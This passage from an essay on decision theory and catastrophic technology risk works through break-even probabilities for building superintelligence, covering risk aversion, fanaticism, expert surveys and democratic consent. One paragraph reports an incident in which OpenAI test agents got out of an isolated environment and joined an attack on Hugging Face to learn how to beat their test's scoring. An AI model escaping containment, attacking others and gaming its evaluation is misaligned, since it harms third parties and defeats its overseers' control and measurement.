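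A would be negative if alien settlement did more harm than good. With A = −0.5, the threshold for simple extinction is still close to 100 percent. But if the catastrophe is a takeover by a worthless AI that keeps the aliens out, the formula gives 150 percent, so even a certain takeover would be better than giving up the technology.

This also complicates the choice for people who think human settlement would be bad. If the space would otherwise stay empty, they should reject the technology at any probability of catastrophe. But if others would take 64 percent of it, human settlement would be the less bad outcome whenever alien settlement was more than about 1.6 times as bad per galaxy as human settlement.

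### Harm to civilizations that already exist

In most of these models, expansion stops at a neighbour's border, but a misaligned AI might continue past it. On Finnveden's figures, other civilizations will on average have already settled 95 percent of the reachable universe when anything from Earth arrives, so an AI that could conquer them all would ruin 19 times as much space as humanity would gain from success.

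If aliens would get 78 percent as much value from each galaxy as people would, the loss would be nearly 15 times the value of success, and the threshold would be about 3 percent. If the AI had a one-in-ten chance of conquering the aliens and otherwise left them alone, the threshold would be about 20 percent. Both thresholds hold only if success harms nobody. If people's descendants might also start wars, the expected damage has to be subtracted from S.

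Conquest may be very difficult, because many of the neighbours would have had hundreds of millions of years to prepare. Finnveden mentions Anders Sandberg's suggestion that a defender could destroy its own resources before an attacker captured them, leaving nothing to gain from attacking. He also mentions the opposite worry, that civilizations will attack first for fear that their neighbours will.

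An accident could also do cosmic damage without any settlement. Some physicists think empty space might be able to collapse into a lower-energy state, and that the collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that, on one set of assumptions, such collapses would eventually consume about half the universe if one civilization in a thousand triggered one. This is highly speculative, but if a technology had any real chance of triggering such a collapse, M could be far below zero even though the accident left nobody to suffer.

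### Ceilings on value in a crowded universe

With the saturating curve x/(x + K) and K = 0.01, the threshold for extinction was only 1 percent, but that assumed there was no life elsewhere. Aliens can raise such thresholds a great deal, as in the earlier example with 99 alien systems.

More generally, suppose that B flourishing alien systems exist whatever people do. One human system then adds this fraction of what x systems would add:

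(B + x + K)/[x(B + 1 + K)].

If B and x are both 10²², the fraction is about 2 × 10⁻²², and the threshold for extinction rises from 1 percent to practically 100 percent. The curve is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so each extra system adds nearly as much as the one before.

But people who believe in a low ceiling would need to be almost certain that aliens exist for this to change their choice. The total can't exceed 1, and all 10²² human systems together would add only about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ to it in the crowded universe, compared with nearly 1 in a universe with no other life. If there is even a 0.1 percent chance that no one else exists anywhere, that case dominates the expected value and the threshold goes back to about 1 percent. Self-indication doesn't make people confident enough that aliens exist to avoid this.

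Total value here includes value in parts of the universe that nobody from Earth could ever reach. People can affect about 4.5 percent of the volume of the observable universe, and the whole universe may be infinite. If it is infinite and contains flourishing life throughout, total value is already at its ceiling, so nothing people do can raise it and the formula becomes 0/0. People who want a ceiling could apply it only to the difference humanity makes, which brings back the 1 percent threshold for extinction, along with the problems such views already had.

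## Decision theory and attitudes to risk

Nearly all the thresholds so far assume that people should choose whichever option has the higher expected value. Someone who refuses to bet humanity's survival at those odds might be risk averse. Whether risk aversion favours giving up the technology depends on what they are averse to. They might value each extra galaxy less than the last, give extra weight to bad outcomes, dislike acting on uncertain probabilities, or dread making things worse themselves.

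### Two ways to be cautious

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, accounts for caution about risk entirely through how people value outcomes. If each extra galaxy is worth less than the one before, an even chance of 100 galaxies is worth less than a guaranteed 50. Jones's γ and the ceilings on value both have this effect.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives an example that doesn't fit this account easily. Sheila is a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a slightly higher expected value, but choosing the first seems perfectly rational, and diminishing pleasure can't be the reason.

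Defenders of expected utility theory can reply that utility need not be proportional to value, so Sheila's utility could level off even though her pleasure doesn't. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this "pure" risk aversion. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead keeps the values fixed and changes the weight that people give to probabilities.

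In Buchak's theory, people value a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. The weight w(q) depends on q, the probability of doing at least that well, and rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1. If w(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected value. If w(q) = q², an improvement with an even chance gets a weight of only a quarter, so Sheila would value the riskier reserve at 25 species. Pettigrew treats w(q) = q^1.5 as moderate risk aversion, under which Sheila would value that reserve at about 35 species.

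### Risk weighting and the threshold

Using the technology guarantees at least M and offers an improvement of S − M with probability 1 − p. With w(q) = q², it is worth

M + (1 − p)²(S − M).

Setting this equal to R gives the break-even probability

p* = 1 − √[(R − M)/(S − M)].

Removing the square root gives the original formula. Risk weighting therefore replaces the lowest acceptable chance of success with its square root, so a minimum of 1 percent becomes 10 percent. The table sets S = 1.

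| R | M | p* with expected value | p* if w(q) = q^1.5 | p* if w(q) = q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0 | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 37% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| near 0 | −1 | 50% | 37% | 29% |
| near 0 | −9 | 10% | 7% | 5% |

In the top row, the lowest acceptable chance of success rises by a factor of ten billion but is still only one in ten billion. Anyone who thinks the technology has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of going well should still use it. A steeper weight of q¹⁰, which would make Sheila value an even chance of 100 species at a tenth of one bird, would lower the break-even probability of catastrophe only to 99 percent. If relinquishment is almost worthless compared with success, this kind of risk aversion gives little reason to choose it.

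Risk aversion matters much more when giving up the technology keeps a large share of the value, or when catastrophe is far worse than an empty universe. The break-even probability is low in these cases, and risk aversion cuts it by about half, which could easily reverse a decision about a technology with a 7 or 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

Risk weighting also makes it wrong to replace an uncertain M with its average. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of leading to a universe of suffering worth −10, the expected-value threshold was about 52 percent. With w(q) = q² applied to each outcome separately, the threshold falls to 28 percent. Averaging the catastrophes first gives 31 percent, because the average hides how bad the worst one is.

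### Counting the same caution twice

When M is zero, weighting a probability q as q² gives the same break-even catastrophe probability as leaving probabilities unweighted and letting value rise with the square root of resources. Suppose giving up the technology keeps 25 galaxies and success brings 100. If value is proportional to galaxies and probabilities are unweighted, the threshold is 75 percent. Either the square-root curve or the q² weighting alone lowers it to 50 percent, and both together lower it to 29 percent.

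Either adjustment alone fully explains why someone might value 25 galaxies for certain and a 50% chance of 100 equally. Applying both predicts that the same person would accept about six galaxies in place of the gamble, which is much more cautious than their actual choice.

It is easy to count caution about risk twice, because much of the evidence about diminishing value comes from choices that involve risk. For instance, economists estimate γ partly from investment decisions. If investors give extra weight to bad outcomes, the estimate of γ may already include some of that caution. Adding a q² weight to Jones's model would cut his 4.9 percent threshold to 2.5 percent, but part of that reduction could be double counting.

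The same problem affects what we can infer from people's refusal to gamble with Common-sense utopia. Their refusal to stake it on any coin flip implied that K is below 1 on the saturating curve, but if they weight chances by q², it implies only that K is below 3. Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value by the gambles people should accept, so anyone who uses their scale has already included any caution about chances in S and R.

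People can consistently hold both attitudes. But to apply both, they have to estimate the value of outcomes without relying on gambles, perhaps by asking how much better one guaranteed future is than another.

### Giving up is a gamble too

The table treats R as a guaranteed value, which is reasonable only if people know what will happen without the technology. Suppose instead that without it they have an even chance of settling the cosmos and otherwise achieve almost nothing. A ban is then worth w(0.5)S, and using the technology is worth w(1 − p)S. These are equal when p is 50 percent, whatever the weights are. If R were a guaranteed 0.5, the threshold with w(q) = q² would be 29 percent. Risk aversion favours the ban when its outcome is guaranteed, but has no such effect when both options are gambles for the same prize.

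A ban could also end in disaster. Suppose S = 1 and M = −1, and a ban has a 10 percent chance of ending in something as bad as M, perhaps because a reckless group breaks it, a 10 percent chance of leading to S by another route, and is otherwise worth almost nothing. Its expected value is about zero. With w(q) = q², the break-even probability of catastrophe is 36 percent, compared with 29 percent for a ban that is certain to be worth zero. Someone who supports a ban out of caution should therefore want to know how likely it is to end in disaster, as well as its expected value.

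### Uncertain probabilities

Some people dislike gambles whose probabilities they don't know, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, illustrate this with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. This preference is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory.

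In one common model, people calculate an option's expected utility under every probability they consider reasonable. They give a weight of α to the lowest result and 1 − α to the highest. Ambiguity-averse people have an α above a half.

Suppose that S = 1, M = 0, α = 0.75, and reasonable estimates of p range from 5 to 50 percent. Using the technology is then worth about 0.61, as if the risk were 39 percent. If relinquishment is sure to be worth 0.7, someone with this α should relinquish the technology. Someone who instead took the middle of the range, 27.5 percent, as the risk would use it.

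But we may know even less about what relinquishment is worth. If reasonable estimates of humanity's chance of settling the cosmos without the technology range from 1 to 99 percent, and staying on Earth is worth almost nothing by comparison, the same person values relinquishment at about 0.26. Someone neutral about ambiguity would value it at 0.5. Ambiguity aversion then strengthens the case for the technology, because the effects of relinquishing it are less certain than the effects of using it.

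Greaves and colleagues make a similar point about philanthropy. The level of extinction risk is already very uncertain, and they see no particular reason to think that trying to reduce it would make the world's prospects more uncertain rather than less.

### Aversion to making things worse

A person might also be cautious about the difference they make, rather than about how well the world goes. These two kinds of caution can lead to different choices. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of settling the cosmos without the technology, and using it carries an independent 40 percent risk of catastrophe. Both staying on Earth and catastrophe are worth almost nothing. Using the technology raises the chance of a settled cosmos from 50 to 60 percent, so anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should use it, however much they dislike risk.

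Now suppose a regulator regards a ban as doing nothing and considers how approval would change the outcome. There is a 30 percent chance that approval gains the cosmos, a 50 percent chance that it makes no difference and a 20 percent chance that it loses a cosmos people would otherwise have had. Weighting these differences by q² gives

−1 + 0.8² + 0.3² = −0.27,

so the regulator refuses. The highest risk this regulator would accept is about 18 percent, although any risk below 50 percent would improve humanity's chances.

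Greaves and colleagues argue that such preferences can't come purely from wanting the world to go well, because they violate stochastic dominance. A ceiling on the difference humanity makes also violates it. The regulator chooses a 50 percent chance of a settled cosmos over a 60 percent chance.

The same attitude can also make groups do worse by their own standards. In another of their examples, two people each choose between saving two lives for certain, with some slight harm, and a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one of them succeeds. If both people gamble, they are sure to save four lives without the harm, but if each is averse to risk in their own results, both will choose the certain option. A catastrophe that kills everyone can't be offset by another gamble's success, so the example is less relevant to superintelligence than the argument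 from stochastic dominance is.

Greaves and colleagues don't claim that promoting the good is all that matters morally. A developer might have a duty not to impose a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it, even if the risk improved humanity's prospects. That could be a good reason to refuse. But this is an argument about rights, and people who make it should defend it on those grounds instead of building it into a formula as risk aversion.

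### Whether risk aversion favours extinction

If risk aversion can justify giving up a technology, it may also justify trying to bring about human extinction. Pettigrew imagines a donor who cares about the long-term future and can support either a Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction, or a Quiet End Foundation, which works to bring it about painlessly. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life and considers four futures. The last column shows the weight each future gets when w(q) = q^1.5.

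| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| A mediocre long future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Either charity could change the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, with the other probabilities adjusting in proportion. Lowering that chance gains about a billion happy years in expected value, because the very happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Under risk weighting, however, the miserable future counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one, so the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

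Pettigrew argues that even people who aren't risk averse may have to accept this. In his example, eight climbers are roped together, and their leader has to choose between a dangerous route to the summit and a safe descent. Five would want to go on and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

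Buchak's own principle is stricter. People should use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless they know that the person affected has a different one. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens find the risk unacceptable. He suggests averaging people's weights and giving cautious people more influence. If people with w(q) = q and people with w(q) = q² each had half the influence, the 50 percent threshold for S = 1, M = −1 and R near 0 would fall to 38 percent.

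Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, takes the opposite view of choices made for others. Snowden argues that Sheila may be as cautious as she likes about her own birdwatching, but that someone choosing between gambles with other people's welfare should maximise expected welfare. If Snowden is right, neither the argument for hastening extinction nor the lower thresholds in this section apply to humanity's choice. The example of the climbers makes this hard to accept without exception, but humanity may lack the safe option that the climbers have.

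The argument also depends on made-up probabilities. With w(q) = q^1.5, the donor should prefer to prevent extinction if the chance of the miserable future is below about 1 in 24 million, instead of the assumed 1 in 10 million, and nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of three. Pettigrew finds that his result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but not for every change in values. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, preventing extinction would be better at this level of risk aversion. It would also be better if the donor's money made surviving futures slightly happier, though more risk-averse donors would need a much larger improvement.

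Another reply is that extinction is irreversible, while people who stay alive can learn whether a miserable future is becoming more likely and try to prevent it. This argument has some merit, but a dictatorship might become permanent before anyone could stop it.

Pettigrew doesn't endorse either charity, and he remains agnostic about whether to accept the conclusion or reject some of the assumptions behind it. His argument is a problem for people who want a ban, because a ban keeps humanity alive and so keeps the miserable future possible. Suppose life under a ban would be either good forever or bad forever, and that the bad outcome would be as bad as the good one is good. Someone with w(q) = q² should then prefer the ban to an empty universe only if the chance of the bad outcome is below 29 percent.

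### Almost certain ruin for a vast prize

Accepting Bostrom's threshold of 1 − 10⁻³⁶ requires fanaticism, the willingness to take a gamble that will almost certainly fail if the prize is large enough. Harris gives the example of a donor choosing between buying mosquito nets, which would almost certainly save a life, and funding a brain-simulation project that is probably physically impossible.

Risk weighting doesn't remove fanaticism. With w(q) = q², Bostrom's figures still justify the technology at any chance of success above 10⁻¹⁸. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any positive probability gets a positive weight, so a large enough prize can always make up for a tiny probability unless value has an upper limit.

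They show that every way of ranking gambles has one of three unattractive features: it is reckless (their word for fanatical), timid or intransitive. If a ranking is timid, sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight reduction in the chance of getting it. If it is intransitive, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The proof generalises the series of 50,000 trades used earlier to argue against a low ceiling.

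That series requires prizes far too large for the reachable universe, but a shorter one raises the same problem. On Bostrom's figures, a settled cosmos is 36 tenfold increases away from life on Earth. Suppose each trade makes the prize ten times larger and reduces the chance of success by 12 percent of its current value. Each trade looks attractive on its own, but after all 36 the chance of success is 1 percent. Anyone who would rather keep a good future on Earth than take that final gamble has to say which trade they would refuse, or give up transitivity. The argument is weaker when the final chance is lower. To end with a one-in-a-million chance, each trade has to reduce the chance of success by about 32 percent, and to end at 10⁻³⁶, by 90 percent, which cancels the whole gain from a tenfold larger prize.

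Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger consequences. People who reject it must turn down attractive trades like these. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices can depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. And they may rank two gambles one way while knowing that they would reverse the ranking if they learned more. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible by comparison.

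These are serious problems, but fanaticism has its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless rankings conflict with plausible dominance principles and put any chance of an infinite prize, however tiny, above every guaranteed finite one. If using a technology and giving it up both had some chance of infinite value, the break-even formula could not determine which was better. No known view avoids every problem, so it seems reasonable to be less confident in a threshold the more it depends on tiny chances.

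### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The simplest version of this doesn't work, because people can divide any future into outcomes that are each too unlikely to count. It could also lead people to ignore tiny yearly risks of extinction that add up to near certainty.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better way to ignore small probabilities, which they call tail discounting. People choose a small probability ε and rank each option's possible outcomes from worst to best. They then ignore the outcomes in the worst ε and the best ε of probability, except to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas still reject this view because it leads to an especially extreme kind of timidity.

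Even if the view is right, it makes little difference to the choice about a technology. With ε at one in a million, people would ignore any smaller chance of success, so a threshold of 1 − 10⁻³⁶ would fall to about 99.9999 percent. Even at a 99 percent risk of catastrophe, success has a 1 percent chance, which is far above ε. Someone who wants to reject the technology at that risk or a lower one needs a different reason, such as a higher R or a much lower M.

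The probabilities are much smaller for one person trying to influence the decision. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, a donor might have only a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction. They note that the chance of extinction itself may be quite large, so ignoring the donor's chance means applying the rule to the difference the donor makes. Applying the rule this way causes problems much like those of being averse to risk in one's own results. If every voter ignored their tiny chance of deciding whether to ban a technology, nobody would have a reason to vote, even though their votes together would settle the matter.

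Tail discounting could matter more for the worst outcomes. On the view that value has a low ceiling but no floor, about a 1 in 10²² chance of cosmic suffering was enough to make expansion worse than an empty universe. Ignoring chances that small would remove the problem, but only for people confident the real chance is below the threshold ε. If a misaligned AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the universe with suffering, tail discounters would still have to count that risk.

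## Surveys and forecasts: how much risk people expect and would accept

The thresholds calculated so far range from below 1 percent to almost 100 percent. Acting on any of them also requires an estimate of the actual risk, p, which usually comes from asking experts what they expect. Researchers can also ask people how much risk they would accept, which is close to asking for their break-even probability, p*.

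### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, with four rounds since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied in December 2024, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026.

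The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

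If all these researchers shared a threshold of 10 percent, they would split almost evenly over whether to use the technology. With a threshold of 25 percent, about three-quarters would use it. Someone who trusts every respondent equally and needs a single value of p should use the mean, because the expected value of a gamble with an uncertain risk depends on the average risk. The median doesn't reflect how high the answers above it are, and would still be 10 percent if all of them were 99 percent.

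It is hard to know how well the people who replied represent the rest. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Self-selection can make a large difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard answered a similar question, and their mean answer before the talk was 50.5 percent.

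Wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the extinction result by pointing out that the 2023 survey used four wordings, including one about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and that three produced a median of 5 percent and the other 10 percent. This suggests that small changes in wording make little difference. But in the 2024 survey, respondents gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

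Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the 2023 round and reports critics' worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination. In a different study that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. As Portfolio notes, this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures. People can believe there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry mainly about something else.

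Even a perfect survey of this kind wouldn't quite measure p, because p is the chance of catastrophe if people use the technology, and the survey question also covers futures in which nobody ever builds it. If someone answers 10 percent, thinks nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, and sees a 50 percent chance that anyone will build it, their p must be about 20 percent. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. Disempowered survivors might live well or suffer forever, so two researchers who both answer 10 percent could have very different values of M in mind.

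### How the definition changes the number

Some surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, and the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so a large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

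Three projects by the Forecasting Research Institute show how much the answer depends on the threshold. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a panel survey from May and June 2026. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (washparkprophet, 2023) summarises an earlier tournament for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 people whom the institute brought together because they disagreed.

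| Who answered | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | One AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel | The same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |
| Superforecasters | Any cause kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 9% |
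| Superforecasters | Any cause leaves 5,000 people or fewer | 2100 | 1% |
| Concerned experts | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |

The rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, is the closest to superintelligence. But the panel's 10 percent is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which the superforecasters thought was nine times as likely as near-extinction. If the same ratio held for AI, the risk of extinction would be only about 1 percent. The ratio might be lower for AI, because people in remote places could survive a virus more easily than a superintelligence trying to kill them.

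The panel also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent if progress is rapid. Some of that danger would remain under a ban on AI, so it counts against R.

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 150, although both groups had studied the subject. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse lasting a million years or so. It left out a takeover in which AIs ran a rich economy and tens of millions of people survived but had no control, even though such a takeover could destroy nearly all of S. When the organisers asked instead about more than 60 percent of people dying within five years, the concerned group's estimate rose to 32 percent and the sceptics' to 1 percent.

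Estimates by individual researchers need the same care. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two more estimates of the chance of extinction: about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least 10 percent from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Both spoke to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that acknowledges its interviewees aren't a representative sample.

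Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Although the headline mentions extinction, this isn't an estimate of extinction risk, because people could lose control permanently and survive.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test environment, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to beat it. This shows that a leading developer can lose control of systems it is testing, but it doesn't measure the chance that a superintelligence would take over the universe.

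The incident should raise p only to the extent that such incidents are more likely if AI will end in catastrophe than if it won't. If they are twice as likely, someone who started at 10 percent should move to 18 percent, and if they are five times as likely, to 36 percent. If developers would have such accidents either way, the estimate should hardly change. Nobody has the data to determine how much more likely they are.

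### How much risk people say they would accept

Few people have named the risk they would accept, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI. His "Faust parameter" is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he said it might be as high as 0.02. With M = 0, a value of 0.02 implies that R is 98 percent of S, so having the answers would make the future about 2 percent more valuable. The figure covers only those answers, and Aaronson might accept a larger risk for a settled universe or a cure for ageing.

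Some readers took the 2 percent for his estimate of p. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked about it, Aaronson also gave about 2 percent as the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. But he thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he supports continuing AI research with extreme caution. If AI is as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, humanity's chance of survival doesn't change, and the decision depends on AI's other benefits.

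The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals between April and July 2026 about how much risk of an AI catastrophe they expected and how much they would accept. Forty percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable.

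This doesn't show that p is at least p* for a majority, because the survey was about a different choice. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the acceptable level of risk was for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI, and someone could reject that race without wanting to give up AI forever. Ten million people are also only about 0.1 percent of humanity. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the survey.

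Polls about the pace of AI don't measure a threshold of acceptable risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29 percent preferred the current pace and 34 percent preferred a slower one. Since 51 percent put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10 percent or more, at least about a sixth of the researchers apparently saw that much risk and still didn't want AI to slow down. They might accept the risk or doubt that slowing down would reduce it.

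More recent surveys suggest more support for caution, though the samples differ. Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, of whom nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping it. Neither result shows how many would give up superintelligence permanently, since many people who want a pause hope to use the technology later.

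The public is even more pessimistic. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. We can't infer from this that chatbot users accept an enormous risk, because one person giving up chatbots wouldn't make humanity safer.

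### Why stated tolerance is so low

Hardly anybody who names a figure comes close to the thresholds of almost 100 percent that Bostrom's estimates give when every life counts equally.

One reason is that people are bad at grasping scale. Schubert, Caviola and Faber, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), asked people to compare a world with no catastrophe, a world where a catastrophe kills 80 percent of people, and a world where it kills everyone. Most thought the larger loss was between the first two worlds. Far more thought it was between the last two after being asked to imagine a long and very good future.

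But insensitivity to scale alone can't explain a tolerance of 2 percent. Someone who judged a future by the number of zeros in its population would consider the 10⁵² lives of a settled cosmos only 3.25 times as good as the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth. That person should still accept a risk of up to 69 percent.

A ceiling on value can explain a 2 percent threshold only if the ceiling is very low. On the saturating curve, that threshold corresponds to a K of about 0.02, where one flourishing star system provides 98 percent of the achievable value. A more ordinary explanation is that people who refuse a gamble expect to keep their other options. Someone who thinks humanity has a 98 percent chance of reaching the stars without the technology would also have a threshold of 2 percent, even if every galaxy counted equally. To rule out this explanation, a survey would have to make clear that refusing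 means staying on Earth forever.

Many people care mainly about those already alive, which removes the cosmic stakes. This alone needn't make them cautious, since Bostrom's 97 percent result counts only people already alive. To reach a low break-even probability, they would also have to doubt that people could live for 1,400 years, or think that extra wealth benefits people much less as they get richer, as Jones's lowest cutoffs assume.

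People who distrust risk estimates may state a much lower tolerance than they really have. If someone would accept a real risk of up to 10 percent but believes published risks are five times too low, they should refuse any technology with a published risk above 2 percent. Such distrust has some basis, since AI researchers' median estimate doubled in about a year.

People may also distrust the promised benefits. Suppose someone is told that success would double the value of the future, but thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of that and that otherwise success would change nothing. Their threshold falls from 50 to 9 percent. But when the prize is 10³⁶ times as valuable as life on Earth, the same doubt makes no practical difference, so this kind of distrust can't justify a low threshold if value is counted linearly.

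Other people refuse because the risk would fall on everybody. Someone who would accept a 20 percent risk to their own life might still think that nobody has the right to impose a 1 percent risk on eight billion others. Their refusal at 1 percent wouldn't show how much they value success.

### Whether the world has to consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom calculates what would benefit existing people but doesn't mention asking them. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a prohibition. But he thinks it reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, which he calls "the most momentous action ever in the history of humanity".

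Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's model reflects what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question crazy and wouldn't answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He cites no survey for this, but it seems likely. Even if people are confused about their own interests, he considers it unacceptable paternalism to act on that when the risk is so high.

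Majority consent would replace a calculated threshold with one chosen by voters. Suppose five people would accept risks of 1, 1, 2, 50 and 99 percent. Their average is about 31 percent, but a majority would approve only a risk of 2 percent or less. If approval needed four votes out of five, the limit would be 1 percent. A few people with very high thresholds can raise the average a lot without changing the result of the vote.

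The main reply, which follows from Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, is that giving up the technology also imposes deaths from age and disease on people who didn't choose to give it up. A person with a fatal disease might want to take the gamble, and a ban would stop them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks refusing needs no justification. It is less effective against Häggström's rule, because people with fatal diseases could vote too. But the rule does favour refusal when neither side has a majority. That default makes sense to people who think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and we can work out how much worse they must think it is.

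Suppose that success would save everyone now alive, that catastrophe would kill them all, and that each death the technology causes counts as much as w deaths it could have prevented. Counting only these deaths, using the technology is better than never using it if the probability of catastrophe is below 1/w. Someone who treats the two kinds of death equally would accept any risk below 100 percent. Someone who rejects a 10 percent risk must think that causing a death is at least ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, and someone who rejects a 2 percent risk must think it at least 50 times as bad. Many people might accept such ratios for deliberate killing, but a developer who hopes to save everyone would not be killing deliberately, and the benefits are far from certain.

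A majority vote also isn't consent in the usual sense. If most patients in a hospital agree to a dangerous operation, the surgeon still can't operate on those who refuse. The outvoted minority would bear a risk they had rejected, and future generations would have no vote, though either decision would affect them. A vote might still be the fairest procedure available, since people who object can't opt out of a technology that can kill everyone. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that risk analysts set accepted limits for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and argues that limits for AI need to come from democratic deliberation, which hasn't yet produced any.

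Häggström wants the consent to be informed, which may be the hardest part to arrange. Voters would need to know the risk, but among the forecasters who disagreed about AI, the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent and the concerned group at 20 percent. Whether voters who would accept a 2 percent risk should approve the technology therefore depends on which group they believe.
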